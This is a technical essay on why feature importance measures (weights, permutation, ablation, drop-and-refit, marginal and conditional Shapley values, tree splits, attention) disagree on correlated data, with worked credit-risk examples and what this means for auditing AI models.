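# Disagreement among feature importance measures and what it means for AI auditing

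## Four ways to score a feature, and a model on which they disagree

A feature importance measure scores how much each input matters to a predictive model. A model is a rule that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. A bank's credit model, for example, takes facts about an applicant, such as income and age, and returns an estimated risk of default. A computer has usually worked out this rule from records of past borrowers. Most people see importance scores sorted into a ranking.

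Local importance is how much a feature matters to a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant's loan, while global importance is how much it matters across a whole population. A feature can matter a great deal for one applicant but little on average.

An analyst can score a feature in four basic ways: read off the weight by which the model multiplies it, shuffle its values and see how much worse the predictions become, remove it altogether, or divide the credit for the result among all the features by a rule from game theory. Removal can be done with or without retraining the model, and the difference between the two is large. For a linear model whose features are on one scale and independent of each other, all of these methods rank the features in the same order. The rankings can differ when features are correlated, meaning that their values move together, so that one partly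 predicts the other, as with income and credit limit. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two features follow a straight-line relation, with 0 meaning no such relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

Importance measures also disagree on real data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict a bike-sharing scheme's daily rentals. The data cover 731 days and 12 features, including temperature, season and wind speed, and the model explains 90% of the variance on test data. They scored the features once by shuffling each feature's values and once by retraining the model without each feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data were in the top six both times, but in different positions. Neither ranking contains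 an error, so an analyst who wants to know which feature matters most has two answers and no obvious way to choose between them.

### What a score can be about

The disagreement is easier to understand when we consider what each score measures. People who ask whether a feature is important may mean at least three different things.

They may want to know which features this particular trained model uses. If changing an applicant's age never changes the model's output, the model does not use age, even if age is strongly associated with default in the data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures this use as "model reliance", which is how much one fixed model's accuracy depends on a feature.

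Or they may want to know what the training procedure tends to produce. For example, whether a bank could build an equally good model without postcodes depends on what the procedure would find in the remaining data. This can be tested by fitting a model with the feature and again without it, then comparing the two. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" and point out that, because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

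Finally, they may want to use the model to study the world, and so ask which features carry information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may ask which ones are associated with the disease at all, or whether one still helps predict it once the others are known. A noisy copy of a good biomarker is associated with the disease but adds nothing once the original is known. Conversely, if an outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict it, but the two together predict it perfectly. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can give insight into more than one of these kinds of association at a time.

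In the most recent attempt to formalize these distinctions, *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define what it means for a feature to have no importance. A feature has no functional importance if the model's output never depends on it; no statistical importance if it is independent of the outcome, either by itself or given all the other features; no predictive importance if the best achievable error is the same without it; and no causal importance if setting it to a different value by intervention leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. These definitions agree in simple settings but can differ when features are correlated. Two methods that disagree about a feature may therefore both be right under different definitions, and the paper advises against swapping methods, or benchmarking one against another, unless both target the same definition. Establishing causal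 importance requires assumptions about how the data came about, and none of the scores below can do it alone.

### Why auditors want rankings

According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, there is no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and laws that use the term may mean anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. In all these uses, somebody checks a system, or an organisation's claims about it, against some standard. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding version in which third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information, which can include model internals.

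Auditors want feature scores because machine learning models often arrive at rules that are difficult to understand or interrogate. By contrast, the UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* explains that the basis of a traditional algorithm's rule is usually transparent. A ranked list of features looks like a summary of the learned rule, and a reviewer can check it against common sense.

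This has become most routine in credit risk. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at the bank UniCredit, lists tests for internal auditors. One uses SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions, to help check whether the model's results are interpretable and make business sense. Another checks whether the results discriminate against people on the basis of sensitive attributes. The paper also summarises the European Banking Authority's recommendation that a bank's senior management should have a good understanding of a model's "key drivers", which more or less presupposes a ranking of features. The Alan Turing Institute's *Perturbation Based*, a page in a catalogue of techniques for checking AI systems, lists both SHAP and permutation importance as ways to quantify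 what a feature contributes.

External audits have also used feature rankings. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit by the news outlet The Markup of how Amazon's website recommends products. Outsiders cannot inspect Amazon's model, so one approach is to train a "mimic" model to imitate it and explain the mimic instead. The paper built several mimics and found that the SHAP explanations of two random forests, The Markup's own and one with default settings, contradicted each other. The problem there is partly that auditors have several models to choose from. In the rest of this section, the measures disagree about a single model that is fully known.

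### The formulas

Y is the outcome, f is the trained model, Xj is the feature under study, and X−j is all the other features. The loss L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, which here is always the squared error, (Y − prediction)². E[…] is the average over the population.

**Weights.** A linear model with p features has the form

f(X) = b + w1 X1 + w2 X2 + … + wp Xp

and the score of feature j is the size of its weight, |wj|. If the feature goes up by one unit while the others stay put, the prediction moves by wj.

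**Permutation importance.** Shuffle the feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and feed the result to the same model:

Permutation(j) = E[L(Y, f(X′j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where X′j is the shuffled feature. The score is the rise in the model's error. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two errors to their difference, so that a score of 2 means that the loss doubles and a score of 1 means no reliance. The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors, which is why the difference serves better below.

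**Ablation.** Replace the feature by a fixed value c, often its mean, and do not retrain:

Ablation(j) = E[L(Y, f(c, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The score is how much the model's error rises when that feature is set to the same value for everyone. Researchers who study neural networks apply the same operation to a network's internal components.

**Drop-and-refit importance.** Delete the feature from the data and train again. This is also known as LOCO, for "leave one covariate out":

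Drop-and-refit(j) = E[L(Y, f−j(X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f−j is a second model, trained by the same procedure on the remaining features. The score is the rise in error after this retraining, which can compensate for the missing feature. An analyst can also score a whole group of features G by dropping it and retraining on the rest.

**Shapley values.** Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised these in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among players who had earned it together. Let the features join one at a time in some order, and note how much the payoff v rises when feature j joins. Then average over all possible orders:

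Shapley(j) = (1/p!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the p! orders of the p features, and S is the set of features that come before j in each order. The shares always add up to the difference between the payoff with every feature and the payoff with none.

The formula leaves open what the payoff is. For a local explanation it is the model's prediction for one case, averaged over whatever features have not yet joined. SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", is a family of methods that compute or approximate this. To turn it into a global score, analysts commonly average the absolute SHAP values over many cases. Alternatively the payoff can be global from the start. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use explained variance, which is the part of the outcome's variance that one can predict from the features in S:

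v(S) = Var(E[Y | features in S])

They divide this by the total variance so that the shares add up to one. Without this division, the shares add up to the total variance.

### Filling in a missing feature

A model that takes three inputs cannot run on income alone, so "the prediction when only income is known" has to mean an average of the model's predictions over possible values of the other two features. There are two ways to pick those values.

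Marginal replacement draws the missing values from the whole population, ignoring the known features, while conditional replacement draws them from cases whose known features are similar. If a man is two metres tall and his weight is missing, marginal replacement gives him the weights of randomly chosen people, some of them very small, whereas conditional replacement gives him the weights of other men of about two metres. The names vary between papers. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the two kinds of Shapley values "interventional" and "observational", while *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional kind, reports that "marginal" and "conditional" are now the common names.

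Standard permutation importance is marginal because shuffling a feature breaks every link between it and the other features. A conditional version shuffles the feature only among cases whose other features match. Shapley values can be marginal or conditional, and the label "SHAP" does not specify which. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the payoff by conditional replacement but approximated it by marginal replacement.

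For a linear model the marginal version is very simple. The SHAP value of feature j for one case is

SHAP(j) = wj × (xj − mean of Xj)

i.e. the weight times the feature's distance from its average. A feature with zero weight gets zero. Under conditional replacement this is no longer so, because knowing an unused feature changes what one expects of the features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues show it on US health survey data covering 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index nothing. Conditional SHAP gave it a share of the credit, at the expense of the other features.

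The usual objection to conditional replacement is that it credits features the model never uses. With marginal replacement, the problem, as *shapr* stresses, is extrapolation, which means evaluating the model on implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data, where its output means little. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, notes that recommendations in the literature conflict and sides with marginal replacement, arguing that conditional replacement is fundamentally unsound from a causal point of view.

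Chen and colleagues think that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and they ran one experiment to support each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set up to ten of the top features to their means, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. I would not read too much into the size of this gap, because in this type of model a feature's marginal value is the change from setting that feature to its mean, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better on this test.

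In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list, because it gave credit to true genes that the model had left out. Rozenfeld's advice is sensible for someone who has to explain a particular model, but a biologist wants to find the genes that affect the response, whether or not the model uses them.

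### One model, three orders

A small example makes it possible to work out every score by hand. Let X1 be an applicant's income, X2 the average income in the applicant's neighbourhood, and X3 the number of years in the current job. All three follow the Gaussian bell curve and are standardised, i.e. on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The outcome, some measure of ability to repay, is

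Y = X1 + 0.6 X3

with no noise. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, recovers exactly this rule, since no other linear rule has zero error. The trained model therefore ignores the neighbourhood. Its weights are 1, 0 and 0.6.

Permutation importance is computed by shuffling one feature at a time. When X1 is shuffled, the model predicts X′1 + 0.6 X3, where X′1 is the shuffled value, so its error is X1 − X′1. This is the difference between two independent variables of variance 1, so the average squared error, and the score for X1, is 1 + 1 = 2. Shuffling X2 doesn't change the predictions, so its score is 0. Shuffling X3 gives a score of 0.6² × 2 = 0.72.

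Mean ablation sets X1 to 0 for everybody. The error is then X1 itself, which has an average square of 1, so X1 scores 1. X2 again scores 0, and X3 scores 0.6² = 0.36. These are half the permutation scores, because ablation only removes the right value, while shuffling also replaces it with a wrong one. Shuffling X1 gives a mean squared error of 2, which is larger than the 1.36 from ignoring all the features and predicting the average for everyone.

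A feature's marginal SHAP value for one applicant is its weight times its distance from the mean, which gives x1, 0 and 0.6 x3. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the global scores are about 0.80, 0 and 0.48.

The neighbourhood begins to matter with drop-and-refit. When X1 (income) is dropped, retraining replaces it with its best substitute, 0.9 X2, so the new model is 0.9 X2 + 0.6 X3. Mean squared error rises by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the variance of the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict. Dropping X2 leaves the error unchanged, while dropping X3 raises it by 0.36 because X3 has no substitute.

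For the Shapley values of explained variance with conditional replacement, one needs the payoff of each subset. X1 alone explains 1.00 of the variance, X2 alone 0.9² = 0.81, and X3 alone 0.36. X1 and X2 together still explain only 1.00, X1 and X3 explain the full 1.36, and X2 and X3 explain 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. The six orders then give these contributions:

| Order of joining | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
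| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 |

The credit in each ordering depends only on whether income or neighbourhood is added first. The first one added is credited with what the two have in common, and averaging over the orderings splits that credit evenly. Iooss and Prieur derived the general version for a model Y = X1 with an unused feature X2 whose correlation with X1 is ρ. The Shapley shares of X1 and X2 are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2, and the counterparts of their drop-and-refit scores are 1 − ρ² and 0. They also showed that an independent feature that enters the model additively, as X3 does here, keeps its own share.

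Side by side, the scores look like this:

| Measure | X1 (income) | X2 (neighbourhood) | X3 (years in job) | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Average absolute marginal SHAP | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 | X1, X3, X2 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 | X3, X1, X2 |
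| Shapley, explained variance, conditional | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 | X1, X2, X3 |

The model is perfect and every number is an exact population value or a rounding of one, so the rankings would still disagree with more data or a better fit. The first four measures reflect what the trained model uses. Drop-and-refit measures what the training procedure can do without, and it ranks years in the job first because no other feature can replace it. The conditional Shapley values measure information about the outcome. They rank neighbourhood, which the model does not use, above years in the job, which it does. Neighbourhood alone predicts 81% of the variance in Y, compared with 36% for years in the job alone.

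The four measures that rank the features in the same order still differ on how much more important one feature is than another. Years in the job is 60% as important as income by weight or marginal SHAP, but 36% as important by permutation or ablation, because those two use squared error, which squares the weights.

The choice of replacement can also reorder the reasons for a single decision. An applicant one standard deviation below average on all three features has a prediction 1.6 below average. Marginal SHAP attributes −1 to income, 0 to the neighbourhood and −0.6 to years in the job, so income is the main reason for the low score. With conditional replacement, learning the neighbourhood first lowers the expected prediction by 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for income. Averaging over the orders gives −0.55 for income, −0.45 for the neighbourhood and −0.6 for years in the job, which becomes the main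 reason. Permutation importance changes too. If the shuffle preserves the correlation between income and neighbourhood, the score of income (X1) falls from 2 to 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, below the 0.72 of years in the job (X3).

At a correlation of 0.5, all six measures give the same order. Drop-and-refit ranks X3 above X1 once the correlation exceeds 0.8, where 1 − ρ² falls below 0.36. The conditional Shapley value of X2 overtakes that of X3 at a correlation of about 0.85, where ρ²/2 exceeds 0.36. At 0.99, the drop-and-refit score of X1 (income), which has the largest weight in the model, is down to 0.02. These thresholds are specific to this example. A larger weight on X3 would lower the drop-and-refit threshold and raise the Shapley threshold.

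X2, neighbourhood income, is the awkward feature for an auditor. Suppose that it closely tracks ethnicity. The model doesn't use it, and four of the measures (five, with drop-and-refit) give it a zero. But the model's predictions still have a correlation of 0.77 with neighbourhood income, because the model uses income, which is correlated with it. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional Shapley values to detect this sort of hidden dependence on an excluded feature, and add that a plain correlation analysis would also find it. An audit report that gave only the zero would be accurate about the model's inputs but could easily mislead a reader who cared about its outputs.

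Scoring X1 and X2 as one group partly remedies the low drop-and-refit score for income. With both removed, the refitted model is 0.6 X3 and its error is the whole variance of X1, so the group scores 1.00, against 0.36 for X3. Together, these scores account for the total variance of 1.36. The three individual scores add up to only 0.19 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.55, because dropping just income or just neighbourhood doesn't reveal the 0.81 they share. However, the group score doesn't show which of the two features the model uses, and someone has to decide beforehand which features to group.

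## Weights and other scores built into the model

Some models already contain numbers that look like importance scores. A linear model has weights, a forest of decision trees has a record of its splits, and many neural networks that process text compute "attention" weights over the words. Analysts often rank features by these numbers because they take almost no extra work to obtain.

### What a weight means

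A weight is the change in the prediction per unit of a feature, so its size depends on the unit. A model that multiplies income in euros by 0.00002 makes the same predictions as one that multiplies income in thousands of euros by 0.02, so changing the unit can change a feature's rank by raw weight. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation, but the ranking then depends on the population instead. Age varies less among university students than among the public, so age has a smaller standardised weight in the same model when the applicants are students.

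The harder part is holding the other features fixed. To estimate the weight of income separately from that of neighbourhood income, the regression needs applicants whose incomes differ while their neighbourhoods are equally rich. If the two features are closely correlated, the data contain little variation of this kind. In the three-feature example this did no harm because the outcome had no noise. With noise of variance σ² and n cases, the estimated weight ŵ1 of one of two standardised features with correlation ρ has variance

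Var(ŵ1) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

The term 1 − ρ² is the variance of the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict, and the regression learns w1 from that part alone. Suppose that both true weights are 0.5, the noise has variance 1 and there are 100 cases:

| Correlation | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Standard error of ŵ1 | Chance that ŵ1 is negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.12 | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 1.5% |
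| 0.99 | 50.25 | 0.71 | 24% |

The two estimates also tend to err in opposite directions, since their errors have a correlation of −ρ. One sample might give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the next 1.2 and −0.2. When the features have a correlation of 0.99, roughly half the samples give one of them a negative weight, and a reader might conclude that living in a rich neighbourhood counts against an applicant.

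Accuracy hardly reveals the problem. The predictions of those two models differ by 0.7(X1 − X2), which has a standard deviation of only 0.1, compared with about 1 for the predictions themselves. The data determine the sum of the two weights well, but not how to divide it between the features. The variance of the estimated sum falls as the correlation rises. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives more stable weights because the penalty pulls them towards each other, but this stability is not evidence that the features matter equally.

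### Weight without information

More data cure this instability, but a feature can also receive a large and perfectly stable weight while carrying no information about the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case with two measurement channels:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

Here s is the brain signal that the model should recover and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best model is x1 − x2, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. If s and d are independent and have the same variance, x2 alone explains none of the variance of s, x1 alone explains half, and the two together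 explain all of it. The paper warns that a surgeon who read such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

In a second example from the same paper, the two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This is again partly due to units, because the second channel varies much less. When two features are standardised and only one correlates with the outcome, the least-squares weight of the other, the suppressor, is always −ρ times that of the informative feature, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. With standardised channels, the second channel's weight in this example would be about 0.43 times as large as the first's. The more strongly a suppressor correlates with the informative feature, the closer its weight gets in size to that feature's, starting from near zero when the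 correlation is weak.

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to convert weights into "activation patterns". Weights describe how to combine the channels to recover the signal, whereas a pattern describes how strongly the recovered signal shows up in each channel. For a model with one output ŝ, the pattern is

aj = Cov(xj, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

For several outputs, the pattern is A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹, where W is the weight matrix and Σx and Σŝ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. In the heartbeat case, the output is s, which has zero covariance with x2, so the pattern is (1, 0), with zero for the suppressor, x2.

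The same paper notes that, for ordinary least squares, the pattern produced by this transformation amounts to each feature's covariance with the outcome, which an analyst could compute without a model. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticises the pattern for depending on the weights only through the predictions. Very different weights, including some that ignore whole areas of a brain image, can predict well, so the pattern does not reliably show what the model uses. In the three-feature example, neighbourhood income has zero weight, but its covariance with the predictions is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for years in the job.

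### Do other attribution methods credit suppressors?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-feature problem much like the heartbeat case. Most of the importance measures gave the suppressor a nonzero score, including permutation importance, LIME, and both marginal and conditional SHAP. Another was integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the output's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline, such as a black image. Activation patterns and a few other methods that account for correlations in the data gave the suppressor a score of zero.

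In an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 tiny images at each of several signal strengths. The signal appeared only in the left half of each image, and a distracting pattern partly overlapped it and extended into the right half. They measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1.

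The problem also occurs in non-linear models. Clark and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 methods on images of simple block shapes. Most explanations got worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which turns some of them into suppressors. In two of the settings with correlated backgrounds, a plain edge-detection filter, which has no access to the model, found the relevant pixels better than nearly all the attribution methods. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to non-linear models by fitting a linear approximation around one case and computing the pattern from similar cases. In their three-feature test, LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients all assigned importance to the suppressor, while the new method assigned it almost none.

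Stefan Haufe co-authored all these tests, so they do not independently confirm each other. But the linear results do not need independent confirmation, because anyone can check them by hand.

### Is it a mistake?

Crediting a suppressor is an error if importance means association with the outcome, but not if it means use by the model. In the heartbeat case, the model uses x2 even though x2 is not associated with the outcome.

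Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue for requiring the second. People use explanations to check models against expert knowledge, discover associations and choose interventions. Haufe and colleagues argue that all of these uses assume a highlighted feature is associated with the outcome. A doctor who sees age near the top of a list will probably infer that age is related to the disease. But the model may be using age only to correct blood pressure readings for their normal rise over a lifetime.

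*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how misleading such an interpretation can be. In its example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is 129 both for a diabetic who ate 10 grams and for a healthy person who ate 110. At a given glucose reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so conditional Shapley values count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for prediction, but it would be wrong to conclude that eating more carbohydrates helps prevent diabetes. The paper's own version of Shapley values removes the effect, but it requires the analyst to know which variables cause which.

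The argument for crediting suppressors is that the model uses them. Changing x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the prediction by exactly the amount that the weight implies, and a score of zero would hide this. Even *Explainable AI needs formalization* states that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses. Requiring each feature to be associated with the outcome on its own also excludes too much. It would reject both of the coin flips that predict an outcome perfectly together but not at all separately, and Martin and Haufe accept that one-feature-at-a-time scores miss such interactions. The test by Gjølbye and colleagues has the same structure, since neither of the two features that their method rightly credits is associated with the outcome on its own.

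A nonzero score for a suppressor correctly tells an auditor that the feature enters the calculation, but it should not be read as evidence that the suppressor is itself related to the outcome. This distinction matters for protected attributes such as sex or race. Suppose a hiring test is biased in favour of one group and the model subtracts the bias. Haufe and colleagues point out that a nonzero weight on group membership may then make the output independent of group. They describe such a model as invariant to the suppressor, but this holds only if the test score changes along with group membership. If a clerk changes only the recorded group, the prediction changes. An audit can report both facts by giving the attribute's weight and its correlation with the model's output.

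A recent experiment poses a problem for both definitions. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first set clearly relied on the watermark, since their accuracy score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common in both classes. Yet for the five attribution methods tested, whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance score, while whether it was present in the test image explained 45–67%. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, two of the methods gave watermarked areas less importance than before. Those scores seem to depend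 more on the pixel values than on anything the network had learned.

### Splits in decision trees

A decision tree splits cases into ever smaller groups according to whether a feature is above or below a threshold. The training algorithm chooses each split to minimise the variation in outcomes within the new groups. A feature's split-based score, or "mean decrease in impurity", is the sum of the reductions in variation from all the splits on that feature, weighted by the share of cases that reach each split. A random forest averages this score over its trees. Because the score is calculated from the training data, splits that overfit also raise it. It is also biased towards features with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split.

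Correlation between features can give irrelevant features the highest importance scores. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that is the sum of two signal features and noise. Three other features had no effect on the outcome, but each correlated at 0.8 with every other feature. When the two signal features also correlated at 0.8 with each other, they got the highest scores. When the signal features correlated at 0.5 instead, all three irrelevant features outranked them, on average over 1,000 runs.

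This happens because a tree considers one feature at a time. In the uneven case, each useless feature resembles a blend of the two signal features and has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, against 0.75 for either signal feature. The useless features are therefore the best single predictors, and the tree tends to choose them for its early splits. A linear regression on the same data would give them weights near zero. Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the cases at each split so that the candidate feature no longer correlates with the others. This improved the scores in their simulations, but it effectively leaves the tree with less data.

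*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) reports a different failure. The paper's simulation had 250 cases and 100 features, of which 50 were correlated with each other and 50 were independent of everything else. Six of the correlated features affected the outcome, and together they explained only 10% of its variance. At very high correlations, the ordinary local split-based score, LIME and a version of SHAP for trees all ranked the independent noise features above the six that affected the outcome. A likely reason is that the trees divide their splits among near-duplicate features, so each gets little credit.

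Local MDI+ ranked the six features highest at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. The result is promising, although the method's developers ran the test. Local MDI+ treats each split as a variable in a linear regression, adds the original features, and fits the regression with a penalty on large weights. A feature's score for one case is its contribution to that regression's prediction. The score describes the refitted regression, not the forest that made the original predictions, so it is better suited to finding real signals than to auditing a deployed forest.

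### Attention weights

Attention weights, which add up to one, set how much each word's internal representation counts when a neural network averages them. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that in recurrent networks these weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these alternative weights were built separately for each input, so they do not show that a trained model could have worked that way. When they trained whole models to attend differently, the results varied between datasets. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the model's decision changed, and usually had to remove more when they ranked by attention than when they used gradient-based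 rankings. Part of the difficulty is that each word's representation also contains information from its neighbours, so a high weight need not mean that the word itself mattered.

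## Shuffling a feature's values: permutation importance and its errors

Weights, splits and attention exist only in certain kinds of model. Permutation importance works on any model an analyst can run, including random forests and neural networks, so an outsider can compute it without seeing inside the model. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and it is now a standard function in machine learning software.

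The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, sets out the algorithm:

1. Measure the trained model's performance on a table of cases, preferably cases that it did not see in training.
2. Shuffle one column of the table and measure the performance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. The feature's score is the drop from the original performance.
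4. Restore the column and go on to the next feature.

Averaging over repeated shuffles matters because the scores vary between shuffles. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes and explains 0.356 of the variance among held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles, a blood measurement labelled s5 scores 0.204 on average and body mass index scores 0.176, but each score varies by about 0.05 from one shuffle to the next. An analyst who shuffled only once would rank body mass index first about one time in three. Averaging reduces this noise but doesn't fix a more serious problem with the shuffled cases themselves.

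### Cases that do not exist

Shuffling a feature is meant to break its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its links with the other features. If a medical table has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still makes predictions for these cases, and the errors count towards the feature's score.

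With numerical features, the shuffled cases are usually implausible rather than impossible, but there can be many of them. In the earlier example, suppose the applicant's income and the neighbourhood's income are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. In the real data, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45, and they differ by more than 1.34 in only about 0.3% of cases. After a shuffle, the standard deviation rises to 1.41, and they differ by more than 1.34 in about 34% of cases. About a third of the shuffled applicants are therefore of a kind almost absent from the training data. These applicants usually account for well over a third of the score, because shuffling tends to change their incomes the most.

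A low correlation coefficient doesn't rule this out. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, simulated two features that are the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but every real case lies on a circle, and shuffling moves cases off it. They propose a way to detect such extrapolation in random forests. A forest predicts the outcome for a case by averaging over the training cases that end up in the same final groups, or leaves, so the distance between the case and those training cases shows how far the forest is extrapolating. The test compares this distance after shuffling the feature with the distance after shuffling a column of random numbers. It flagged the dependent features in simulations with eight features, but lost this ability as the number of features rose towards 250, because all distances become similar in many dimensions.

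### A test with known weights

Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch devised the best-known demonstration of the problem, first posted in 2019, and Borgonovo and colleagues have since repeated it. The outcome is

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5 X7 + 0.8 X8 + 1.2 X9 + 1.5 X10 + noise

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. X1 and X2 are independent in one version and have a correlation of 0.9 in the other, while the remaining features are always independent. Each of the 50 repetitions draws 2,000 cases, trains a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on them, and scores each feature by shuffling its values. The reported ranks are averages over the repetitions. If the ranking followed the weights, X1 to X5 would tie for third place, behind X10 and X9.

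With independent features, the scores from all three models matched the weights. Hooker and Mentch found that forests and networks ranked X1 and X2 higher when the correlation was 0.9, while linear models did not. Borgonovo and colleagues confirmed this for the forest but not for the network, whose scores stayed close to those for independent features.

A theorem from the original work explains the result for linear models. Let r be a least-squares model's error on a case, ŵ the fitted weight of the shuffled feature, x its true value and x′ the shuffled one. After the shuffle, the error is r + ŵ(x − x′), and its square is

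r² + 2rŵ(x − x′) + ŵ²(x − x′)²

The middle term averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. The last term averages to twice the squared weight times the feature's variance. The expected score is therefore

Permutation(j) = 2 ŵj² Var(Xj)

whatever the correlation between the features. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so an implausible case does no special harm.

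The theorem takes the fitted weights as given, but correlation between features makes those weights unstable. In the previous section's example, a pair of features could get weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from one sample, and 1.2 and −0.2 from another sample of the same population. Their permutation scores would be 0.5 and 0.5 in the first sample, and 2.88 and 0.08 in the second.

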